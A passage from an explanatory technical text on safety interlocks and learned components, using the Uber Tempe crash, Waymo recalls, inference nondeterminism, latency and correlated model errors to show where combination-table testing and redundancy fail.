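Lane positions and insulin doses are numbers, so a guard can limit them. Many interlocks instead respond to true-or-false conditions, and engineers check these interlocks by listing every combination of conditions.

A lift, for example, may move only if its doors are shut, its load is within the limit and nobody has pressed the emergency stop. Each condition is either true or false, so there are eight combinations, and the lift may move in only one of them. An engineer can list all eight in a table and test each on the real lift in an afternoon. Twenty conditions would make about a million combinations, which a computer can still check.

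The table covers every position of the doors because the door switch's contact closes only when they are fully shut. If the doors are ajar or jammed by a coat, or if one is missing, the contact stays open and the lift does not move. The designer did not have to anticipate each of these cases.

When a trained model labels objects on a road, testing every combination of categories does not ensure that the car will respond properly to every object. Suppose the model labels each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and further software works out whether the object is in the car's path. Four labels and two positions make eight combinations, and an engineer can check that the car responds properly to each. But these tests start from the label, so they don't show which label the model will give to a child on a scooter or a man carrying a ladder.

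Labels can fail in three ways. The list may lack the case, as when a horse gets loose on a road and the designers thought only of traffic. The list may contain the right category, but the model picks a different one. Or the label may keep changing, such as between "pedestrian" and "bicycle" when someone is pushing a bicycle. Either label might work if it stayed the same, but software that tracks the object's movement may have to start again at every change. A longer list helps with a missing case, and better training data helps with a wrong label, but handling a changing label requires changing the logic that uses it. All three faults occurred within six seconds in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona.

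### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an ATG employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline in tenths of a second.

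The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labeled each object and then predicted its path from two inputs: a goal typical of objects with that label (a vehicle in a traffic lane will probably continue along the lane) and the object's tracking history, which is the list of positions where the system had already detected it.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the software rules relevant to the crash. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a pedestrian's path from her movement, but only if it kept labelling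 her as a pedestrian.

Radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 m) away.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
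| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The sensors worked throughout, and the system kept detecting her until the crash, but it lost track of her movement. Each new label left the software with only one position, which is not enough to calculate a speed. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers about 1.4 m in a second, so positions recorded over one second would have shown an object moving steadily sideways towards the car's lane.

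When a label lasted long enough for a prediction, the prediction was wrong for another reason. Vehicles and bicycles usually travel along a lane, so the software predicted that she would continue up the lane next to the car's. A steadier label, even a wrong one, might have helped, because a longer history of her movement would have increasingly contradicted that prediction.

The list of cases in ATG's software did not include a pedestrian crossing where there is no crosswalk, though the company had good reason to expect one. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. ATG even trained its operators for this case, using motorised dummies as pedestrians.

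An open contact stops the lift because the switch cannot confirm that the doors are shut, but ATG's software labelled objects it could not identify "other" and treated them as stationary. So 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around the woman on her right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer steer around her.

### Whether the car needed labels

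Safety engineers discussed the crash on a mailing list shortly before the NTSB published its final report. Peter Ladkin pointed out that constant relabelling ruled out any rule for recognising that the car was about to hit an object, whatever it was. Replying in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, Driscoll (2019) wonders why developers of self-driving cars care so much about classifying obstacles. He suggests that two categories would be enough for now: things the car must not hit, and things it may hit, such as snow or a plastic bag.

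Such a rule would probably have worked in Tempe, where position and speed were enough to predict the collision. It would remove most of the list, and so most of the chances to pick a wrong entry. Labels would still be useful, because they help predict movement that has not begun. A child and a litter bin on a kerb may both be still, but a driver should slow down only for the child. It is also hard to decide what belongs in each of Driscoll's two categories. Driscoll, who lives in Minnesota, doubts that a car will soon be able to tell a streak of blowing snow from a hard-packed drift in time.

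A cautious design could use both labels and measured movement. A label could make the car more careful than the movement alone requires, for instance near children, but never less careful. ATG's software could discard evidence the sensors had already collected when an object's label changed.

### A second without braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. ATG had introduced this delay, which it called action suppression, because it expected false alarms (false trips, in interlock terms) that would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to.

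ATG's definition of an emergency used two limits. The limit on deceleration was 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 70 per cent of the acceleration of gravity, and the limit on jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, was 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). At that rate the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². If avoiding a collision would exceed either limit, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her when it began.

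After the pause, if the car could still avoid the collision within the limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. If it could not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The car therefore braked more gently when the emergency was worse. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked after it.

The concern about false trips was reasonable. Ladkin notes in the exchange with Driscoll that a car that brakes hard where no human would is likely to cause rear-end collisions. ATG's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these rear-end collisions followed needless braking.

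Conventional interlocks also commonly use a short delay to prevent false trips, because a real hazard persists and electrical noise usually does not. In the storage tank that fills at 0.1 m a minute, the level rises by less than 2 mm during a one-second delay. ATG used a one-second delay in its car, which travelled almost 19 m of the remaining 22 m or so during that time.

It also left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. The NTSB gives her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and lists ATG's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, so the software's faults alone do not explain the death.

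### How fast the car would have hit her

The records allow a rough estimate of what the pause cost. At 1.2 seconds before impact the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, and its later speeds imply that it had about 22.3 m to go. If a car with initial speed v₀ brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d, its final speed v follows from

v² = v₀² − 2ad.

If a is 7 m/s², v² is 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3 ≈ 60, so v is about 7.8 m/s, or 17 mph. The car hit her at 39 mph, and an impact at 17 mph has about a fifth of that energy. The car would also have arrived almost half a second later, which might have given her time to step clear.

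This estimate assumes that the brakes reach 7 m/s² at once, which the jerk limit did not allow. At 5 m/s³, the deceleration after t seconds is 5t m/s², and the car has lost 2.5t² m/s of speed. It would have covered the 22.3 m in about 1.24 seconds and lost only 3.8 m/s, so it would have hit her at about 35 mph. The figure falls to about 31 mph if we include the car's slight slowing for a turn ahead. Removing the pause alone would therefore have helped little, because the jerk limit would have prevented most of the benefit.

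The road and the brakes allowed much harder braking. Tempe police determined that the car could decelerate there at an average of 0.92 times gravity, or 9.0 m/s². At that rate it needed 20.7 m to stop, 1.6 m less than it had. But brakes take a moment to reach full force, and the car would have covered that 1.6 m in less than a tenth of a second, so it would probably still have hit her, though at low speed.

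To stop from 44.7 mph within both limits, the car needed about 42 m, so the software had to recognise the danger at least 2.1 seconds before the car, at that speed, would reach the woman. Radar had detected her 3.5 seconds before that deadline, but by the deadline the software had classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

### The Volvo safety systems

The XC90's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but ATG had set them to switch off whenever its own software was driving. ATG and Volvo said that the Volvo and ATG radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brake module had no way to prioritize one system's braking commands over the other's.

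Volvo later simulated the crash with its systems active, using 20 variations in the woman's speed and direction. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. Even with no action from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In those 17, the car did not have to stop completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk past.

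The simulation assumed ideal sensors and came from the manufacturer, so it may overstate how well the system works. The stated upper limit for pedestrian detection was 43 mph, slightly less than the car's speed. But the British research centre Thatcham Research repeated the crash on a test track at the correct speed, using a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. Together these results are good evidence that the factory system would have saved her life or at least reduced her injuries.

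Ladkin is more forgiving about the decision to switch it off. When two safety systems run at once, engineers have to check every combination of their states for harmful interactions, and two systems with 100 states each have 10,000 combinations. Here the old method of listing combinations became an argument for removing a safeguard, because the larger table was too much work. The NTSB objects that ATG removed the Volvo systems without replacing everything they did. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, ATG had overcome the technical obstacles by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system has priority when.

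### What ATG changed

ATG made several other changes before it resumed testing on public roads that month. The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and can assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. ATG also removed the one-second pause, raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³ and let the car brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe. With the new jerk limit and the same maximum deceleration of 7 m/s², the calculation above gives an impact speed of about 23 mph instead of 35.

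That late braking would have been unnecessary if the software had recognised her earlier. ATG ran the crash's sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software. According to ATG, this version identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked early enough to prevent the crash. The new version contained all of these changes and others, so we cannot tell from the result which of them mattered. Replaying a known crash is also an easy test for software that engineers have just revised because of it, and is little guide to how the software would handle other cases missing from the list.

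The evidence on false trips is similarly limited. ATG reported no increase in needless hard braking after it removed the pause, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. A car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 m from 25 mph and 29 m from 45 mph, so at low speed the software can wait until an object is closer and easier to identify. On faster roads, the false trips might well have returned, along with the pressure to weaken the guard.

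### Robotaxi recalls in 2025 and 2026

Unlike ATG's car, which was a prototype with a person at the wheel, the cars of Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, carry passengers without a driver. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo recalled the cars' software several times because it had handled certain situations badly. Waymo files these recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, on a form that has a field for the cause of the defect. In its filings on gates, school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction, Waymo left that field blank or entered "not reported", so outsiders have to infer what they can about the cause from the description of the defect.

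The NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and mentions 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. It attributes the collisions to the way the car detected the object or the way it responded. That is consistent with the model having no category for a chain across a driveway, the model giving it the wrong category, or the software recognising it and planning badly.

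The filing on floods, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), is clearer. According to the report, on faster roads the car might detect a flooded lane that it possibly could not cross, and slow down without stopping. The car had recognised the hazard but responded inadequately. This is the easiest kind of fault to find by going through a table, provided the table includes "flooded lane".

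Waymo has had more persistent trouble with school buses. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars stopped, but some drove on too early. The NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, traces this to a feature intended to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had been in the software for some time without causing the problem, until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and moved the car to make room.

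A car should stop for a school bus, and it should not block one. Each rule made sense by itself. Checking every combination would have meant deciding which rule takes priority when both apply, but the designers would have needed to know that both could apply at once. Before the August release, the predictions apparently kept that from happening. A change in a predicted intention was enough to make both rules apply with no priority set between them. Waymo's correction gave priority to staying stopped and reached all the cars by 17 November 2025. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions from the fault.

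Waymo cars kept passing school buses after that. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes an NHTSA inquiry, opened in November 2026, into whether the correction was adequate. According to NHTSA, most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction.

In one case, a person supplied the wrong label. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so the mistake was hardly unique to automation. But the question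 combined two conditions, and a "no" could have meant either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Because the car already had reason to stop, its software could have given the answer less weight.

A similar series of incidents occurred in freeway construction zones. The NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, says that cars entered the zones because they failed to recognise them, gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. On 18 May 2026, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction. Because the cars all ran the same software, they were more likely to make the same mistake on the same day than seven human drivers would be.

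Waymo's remedy included better recognition of the zones and a rule that the car slows down when it detects that it may be in one. That rule resembles the lift's door switch, because it makes the car more cautious when in doubt. The problem continued, and Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, counts at least eight further incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. A few days after Waymo updated the software again, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways that month. Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and filed another recall, for which it was still working on a remedy.

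Waymo filed a recall over hand signals on the same day. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that cars had failed to stay stopped for police directing traffic, and that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet. Before one collision, a car had been following an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view. The public accounts do not explain what the software then did with the instruction. If the software dropped the instruction as soon as it lost sight of the officer, the fault would resemble the lost tracking history in Tempe.

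These incidents do not mean that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes the company's chief safety officer as saying that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. That figure, even if correct, is an average over all the cars' driving, most of which does not involve school buses or police officers. The recalls concern particular situations that the cars repeatedly handled wrongly. An interlock's safety argument has to cover such situations, and Waymo's experience suggests that adding them to the software one at a time is slow and that a correction can fail even for a case already on the list.

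### A list of permitted outputs

Even when nobody can list all the situations a system will face, designers may still be able to list what it is allowed to do. For example, an AI could prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical ones.

This list works much like the lift's door switch, since anything not on it is forbidden. Isotretinoin, an acne drug taken as a capsule, can cause severe birth defects. It is not on the list, so the AI cannot prescribe it however badly it misjudges a patient. A doctor can also review the permitted treatments beforehand and ask what harm each could do if given to the wrong patient, which takes far less work than imagining everything a model might get wrong.

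Whether a prescription on the list is safe still depends on the patient, and nobody can list every possible patient. Tazarotene, a topical acne drug, is unsuitable in pregnancy, and any cream can contain something a particular person is allergic to. If the patient has a different skin disease, an otherwise harmless cream does harm by delaying the right treatment, even though it is on the list and would suit someone with acne.

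Such a list would be much less useful in a car, because braking, steering and holding a steady speed all have to be on it, and any of them can kill someone in the wrong situation. Acne suits such a list unusually well because a wrong choice among topical treatments seldom does serious or lasting damage.

Someone still has to catch the unsuitable patients. Suppose doctors check the AI's decisions for the first 500 patients and find no serious mistake. By the 3/n rule that applied to the insulin trials, the true rate could still be as high as about one patient in 170. That may be acceptable for mild harm from a cream. But the check is weak evidence about rare patients whose apparent acne is something worse, because the first 500 may not include any.

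## Repeatable outputs and independent errors

An error-free test on 500 patients or 10,000 pictures is evidence about the next case only if the model keeps behaving as it did in the test. Engineers usually call this property determinism. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) list determinism among the foundations of traditional safety engineering because it makes a system testable, and they argue that AI systems lack it.

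The obvious objection is that a trained network with fixed weights, the numbers that training adjusted, is a deterministic function. It multiplies and adds, and the same picture gives the same answer. That is correct as mathematics, but safety engineers rely on at least four properties that go by the name of determinism:

1. Repeatability: the same input gives the same output.
2. Robustness: a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output.
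3. Bounded response time: the output always arrives within a known time.
4. Stability under updates: a new version behaves like the old one except where its developers meant to change it.

A float switch has all four properties, so nobody needs to distinguish them. Software can easily have some without the others. For example, a program that hashes passwords is repeatable, but changing one letter of the password changes the whole result. Fixing a learned component's weights guarantees repeatability at most, and only if the computer does the arithmetic the same way each time.

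### Why identical inputs can give different results

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

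A network adds up thousands of products to compute each of its internal values. Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large networks, split these sums into parts, work on the parts in parallel and then combine them. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software chooses how to split a sum based on how much work it has to do at once. An online service handles requests from many users in batches, so the answer to one request can depend on how many other people are using the service.

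Language models give different answers to the same question mainly because batch size varies, according to a Thinking Machines Lab analysis quoted by Willison (2025). *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers with deliberate randomness switched off. After engineers made the order of arithmetic independent of the batch, all 1,000 requests produced the same answer.

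That remedy makes the computation slower, because the chip can no longer choose the fastest way to split each sum. Gond and colleagues measured a 63 per cent slowdown in matrix multiplication, the most time-consuming operation. In a group of eleven requests, one that needed repeatable output cut the speed of the whole group by 56 per cent. Better software has reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average of 34.35 per cent, against 61.5 per cent for the first published version. Gond and colleagues instead let the model run at full speed, recompute its output in blocks of fixed size, and go back to the last matching word if the two differ. Some programming frameworks have a "deterministic" setting, but *EigenAI* (2026) warns that it covers only some operations.

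A car that processes its camera images on board mostly avoids the batch problem. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that a single device usually repeats its results from run to run, but that two generations of chip are not guaranteed to add numbers in the same order. The risk for a manufacturer is therefore that the computer in the test laboratory differs from those in the vehicles.

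Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, measured such differences on small embedded computers. They ran one image classifier on the same board with two software libraries. The outputs differed on all 1,000 test images, although the predicted label never changed. On average, the first 15 of the 23 binary digits that hold a number's precision agreed. For a tank level near 9.85 m, the difference would be less than a millimetre, which hardly matters beside a sensor error of 0.1 m. But if a guard compares a score with a threshold, a score very close to the threshold could trip the guard on one computer and not on another.

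The differences disappeared when the researchers converted the network to 8-bit whole numbers. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't matter. Two larger networks then gave identical results on 500 images, on two processors that use different instructions. On some Intel-type processors, though, the order still matters because they cap intermediate sums at a certain size.

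The same researchers also had to discard an early experiment. They had requested one software library, but the system ran a different one without giving an error message. An engineer could also fail to notice such a switch and sign off a configuration that nobody had tested.

Run-to-run variation is a real problem, but it is much easier to manage than a lack of robustness. A developer can keep the hardware and software unchanged, use integer arithmetic and check that the outputs match bit for bit.

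### Nearby inputs

An engineer who sees the tank's interlock stay open at 9.80 m and trip at 9.90 m also knows what it will do at 9.95 m, because its rule is to trip at 9.85 m or above. Each test therefore covers a range of levels. A test of a network establishes the output for only one picture, and no simple rule extends that result to similar pictures.

Trying a few similar pictures doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose a network estimates the tank's level from a picture with a million pixels. Near one particular picture, making any pixel one step brighter moves the estimate by two millionths of a metre, up for some pixels and down for others. If every pixel flickers at random by one step, most of the changes cancel, and the estimate typically moves by

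√1,000,000 × 0.000002 m = 0.002 m.

If every pixel instead changes in whichever direction raises the estimate, the changes add up to

1,000,000 × 0.000002 m = 2 m.

The two altered pictures would look the same to a person. An engineer who tested the network on thousands of randomly flickering copies would conclude that it is accurate to a few millimetres, and would never find the picture that causes a 2 m error.

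Even if nobody is attacking the tank, frost, glare and a smeared lens also change many pixels together. In *FALCON*, Que, Liu and Yao (2026) tested a network that maps the occupied space around a car from six cameras. They scored it by the average overlap between its map and the true one. Slight blur, about one pixel wide, cut the score from 28.9 to 13.8, while doubling the exposure cut it only to 23.4. Tilting the cameras by half a degree had no measurable effect. Blur did the most damage, which would have been hard to predict.

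### Late answers and the watchdog

A watchdog timer is a simple interlock that guards against a stuck computer. The program has to send it a signal at regular intervals, and the watchdog trips if a signal is late. If a conventional controller always finishes in 2 milliseconds (ms) and the watchdog waits 5 ms, a late signal almost certainly means a fault, and the watchdog detects it quickly.

A network's computing time can vary far more, even on a healthy computer. Que and colleagues timed 100,000 frames on each of several devices. On the Jetson Orin, a small computer for vehicles and robots, the slowest frame in the worst run took 4.4 times as long as the median. On one data-centre GPU in a shared cluster, the ratio was 23.6. If the median on the Jetson were 25 ms, a watchdog set to 50 ms would sometimes trip with nothing wrong. Setting it to 110 ms would avoid those false trips, but a car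 at 30 m/s would then travel 3.3 m before the watchdog tripped on a real fault.

The 110 ms figure is only the slowest time in 100,000 frames, which is less than three hours of driving at ten frames a second. Que and colleagues found that the slowest time on the Jetson kept rising as they measured for longer. Industry tests usually report a percentile instead of a maximum. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark for computers in cars, reports the time within which the computer completes 99.9 per cent of runs, partly because a stricter percentile would take weeks to measure instead of about a day. At the same frame rate, one frame every 100 seconds would on average take longer than the reported time.

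The delay itself can be dangerous. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment that added artificial delays to networks that drive a car. With delays of up to 100 ms, the networks completed at least 91 per cent of their routes. At 200 ms, they completed at most 8 per cent and collided on at least 83 per cent.

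An output can also arrive on time but be based on old data. Liu, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception*, ran three networks side by side on camera images arriving 30 times a second and merged their results. A notable share of the images had waited in a queue while 10 to 15 newer ones arrived, so they were up to half a second old. A watchdog that checks only for a signal would not trip. To catch the delay, it has to compare the current time with the time the camera took the image.

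The more thorough remedy is hardware that does a fixed amount of work for every image. Que and colleagues used a configurable chip on which the slowest frame took at most 1.5 times the median in the same test. They could calculate a strict upper limit for only part of the work, about 12 ms per frame, and relied on measurements for the rest. The more consistent timing meant slower processing. The complete network needed about 1.3 seconds per frame, far too slow for driving, so they tested a 100 ms deadline with a lighter workload. It missed the deadline on 0.027 to 0.152 per cent of frames, which at ten frames a second is between one miss every six minutes and one a minute.

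When a frame is late, the watchdog resends the previous map, shifted to allow for the car's movement and marked as stale, instead of stopping the car. All 300,000 frames in the test produced some output no more than 10.2 ms after the deadline. But the old map omits any pedestrian who first appears in the late frame, so the car may promptly receive a map that is missing someone it needs to avoid.

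Que and colleagues estimate that this lowers the share of pedestrians detected by only about 0.003 percentage points on average. The estimate assumes that late frames are unrelated to what is in front of the car. As partial support, they report that in one network whose computing time varied a lot, the time did not depend on the number of objects in the scene. The detector itself is a much bigger problem. On this chip it found only 14.8 per cent of the space that pedestrians occupied, which they say is far too little for a braking system.

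### What an update does to old tests

When engineers correct a line of ordinary software, they can often work out which functions the change affects and retest only those. But retraining a network can change every weight. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in a network's starting values leads to a very different network after training.

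The average error may hide this. Suppose the old network fails on 10 of 10,000 test pictures and the new one on 5. The error rate has halved, but all five failures may be on pictures that the old network read correctly. Comparing the two networks' results picture by picture would show these new failures, and it takes little extra work once the pictures have labels.

Evidence from service is harder to renew. If the old version drove a million kilometres without a serious accident, that record belongs to a network that is no longer in the car. The record still has some value, because a similar network trained on similar data will probably behave similarly in most situations. But somebody has to justify applying it to the new network, and the argument is weakest for rare situations. Waymo's trouble with school buses, for example, began with an update.

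A network may change before it reaches the product even if nobody retrains it. Hu and Prakash, of the chip company SiMa.ai, point out in *Open Source Machine Learning Model Safety Assurance for Embedded Edge Systems* (2024) that developers compress trained models to fit them onto small computers, and that this alters the models' behaviour. They want developers to validate the compressed model against the original. When Que and colleagues converted their network to 8-bit numbers, the measure that makes results repeatable, it kept 92.8 per cent of its original average score, but its score for bicycles fell from 11.5 to 5.5.

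### Misses in consecutive frames

If a network with repeatable outputs misreads a picture, it will misread it again on a second run, so rerunning it doesn't help. Safeguards that use several frames or channels work only to the extent that the errors across them are independent.

Designers often regard a single missed frame as harmless because the next one arrives a fraction of a second later. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1 per cent of frames, and harm requires three misses in a row. If misses are independent, the probability that any given three frames are all misses is

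0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. But successive frames show nearly the same scene. If the detector misses the pedestrian because her coat blends into a hedge, it will probably miss her in the next frame too. If each miss makes the next one 90 per cent likely, the probability is

0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081,

or 0.81 per cent, which is 8,100 times higher. At 20 frames a second, with a pedestrian always in view, a run of three or more misses would begin about once a minute instead of once every 14 hours.

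Requiring more misses helps much less than one might expect. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a safety case about a stopped car ahead. The tracking software forgets the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. With the same assumed rates as before, the probabilities are:

| Misses in a row | Independent misses | Each miss makes the next 90% likely |
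|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.81% |
| 14 | 10⁻²⁶% | 0.25% |

Both detectors miss 1 per cent of single frames, so they score the same on a test that uses unrelated pictures. To distinguish them, developers have to test on continuous video and measure how long the misses last.

A detector also keeps missing people for as long as the cause of the misses persists. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a detector on a large collection of road images. It found about 65 per cent of the people overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Twenty-two cases are too few for a precise rate, but fog lasts across many frames, so a car that enters it may drive for many minutes with its detector performing worse.

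### Two channels with a shared cause

The same error occurs when engineers multiply the failure rates of two channels. Suppose two networks each fail on about 1 per cent of demands. If they fail independently, both fail on one demand in 10,000. Now suppose that fog is present on 1 per cent of demands, and that each network fails half the time in fog and 0.5 per cent of the time otherwise. Each still fails on about 1 per cent of demands overall, but the probability that both fail is

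0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.005² ≈ 0.0025,

or one demand in 400. That is 25 times worse than the simple multiplication, even though the calculation treats the two networks as completely independent once the weather is known.

In general, let q be the probability that a channel fails on a particular input, and p the average of q over all inputs. If both channels find the same inputs hard, they fail together with probability

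p² + variance of q.

The product p² is correct only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard. That may be close to true for two float switches on a tank, but it is clearly false for pictures of roads.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers met this problem in ordinary software long before neural networks became common. In the 1980s, some hoped to make software reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the programs vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

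Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. In 1984, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

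Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. One program from Irvine failed 97 times, and in 94 of those tests one program from Virginia also failed. The Virginia program failed in only 0.23 per cent of all tests, so the two would be expected to fail together less than once if their failures were independent.

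Contact between the students probably does not explain the shared failures, since they occurred across the two universities. Different people made the same mistakes in the same difficult places. In several programs, the check for whether three points lie on a straight line allowed for an angle of zero but not 180 degrees. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact mathematics but not with rounded numbers. About half of all the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

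They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Their experiment covered one fairly small problem.

The result has held up with AI programmers. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a repetition with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, whereas independence predicts about 115. Campos (2026) found in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* that voting among three AI-written programs achieves 43 per cent of the improvement that independence would bring, and voting among five achieves 44 per cent. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure was below 30 per cent. Voting is still worthwhile, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote among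 three programs reduced average failures from about 387 to 131.

### How often models make the same mistake

Recent measurements suggest that the errors of networks that interpret images are at least as closely related as those of the written programs in those experiments. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested models that have to click on the right point in an image. When a model clicked on a wrong point, a second run of the same model agreed with it in 64 to 83 per cent of cases. A run of a different model agreed with it in 29 to 48 per cent.

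A second model is therefore useful for detecting errors, but not dependable. For GPT-6.1, comparing two runs of the same model revealed 4 of 23 errors. Comparing its output with a different model's revealed 14, and the other nine would have passed as confirmed.

Repeated runs of a model can make the same specific mistake. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) had models follow lines through a tangle and give a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42 to 74 per cent of the time, depending on the model, even though a great many wrong sequences were possible. A majority vote among several runs would often have chosen the wrong sequence.

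Researchers measure this with error consistency, which *LAION-C* (2025) defines by counting how often two classifiers are both right or both wrong. If A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected from their accuracies alone, then

error consistency = (A − E) / (1 − E).

Error consistency is 0 for independent errors and 1 if both classifiers always fail on the same images. *LAION-C* reports values from 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. Even 0.15 would be serious in a safety calculation. If two classifiers each err on 1 per cent of images, E is 98.02 per cent, and an error consistency of 0.15 means that both fail on 0.16 per cent of images, 16 times as many as if their errors were independent. The images in *LAION-C* are deliberately unusual and errors on them are common, so the values may not carry over to ordinary driving. But they suggest that a person who checks a model's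 output is not a fully independent safeguard either.

### Different training data and different sensors

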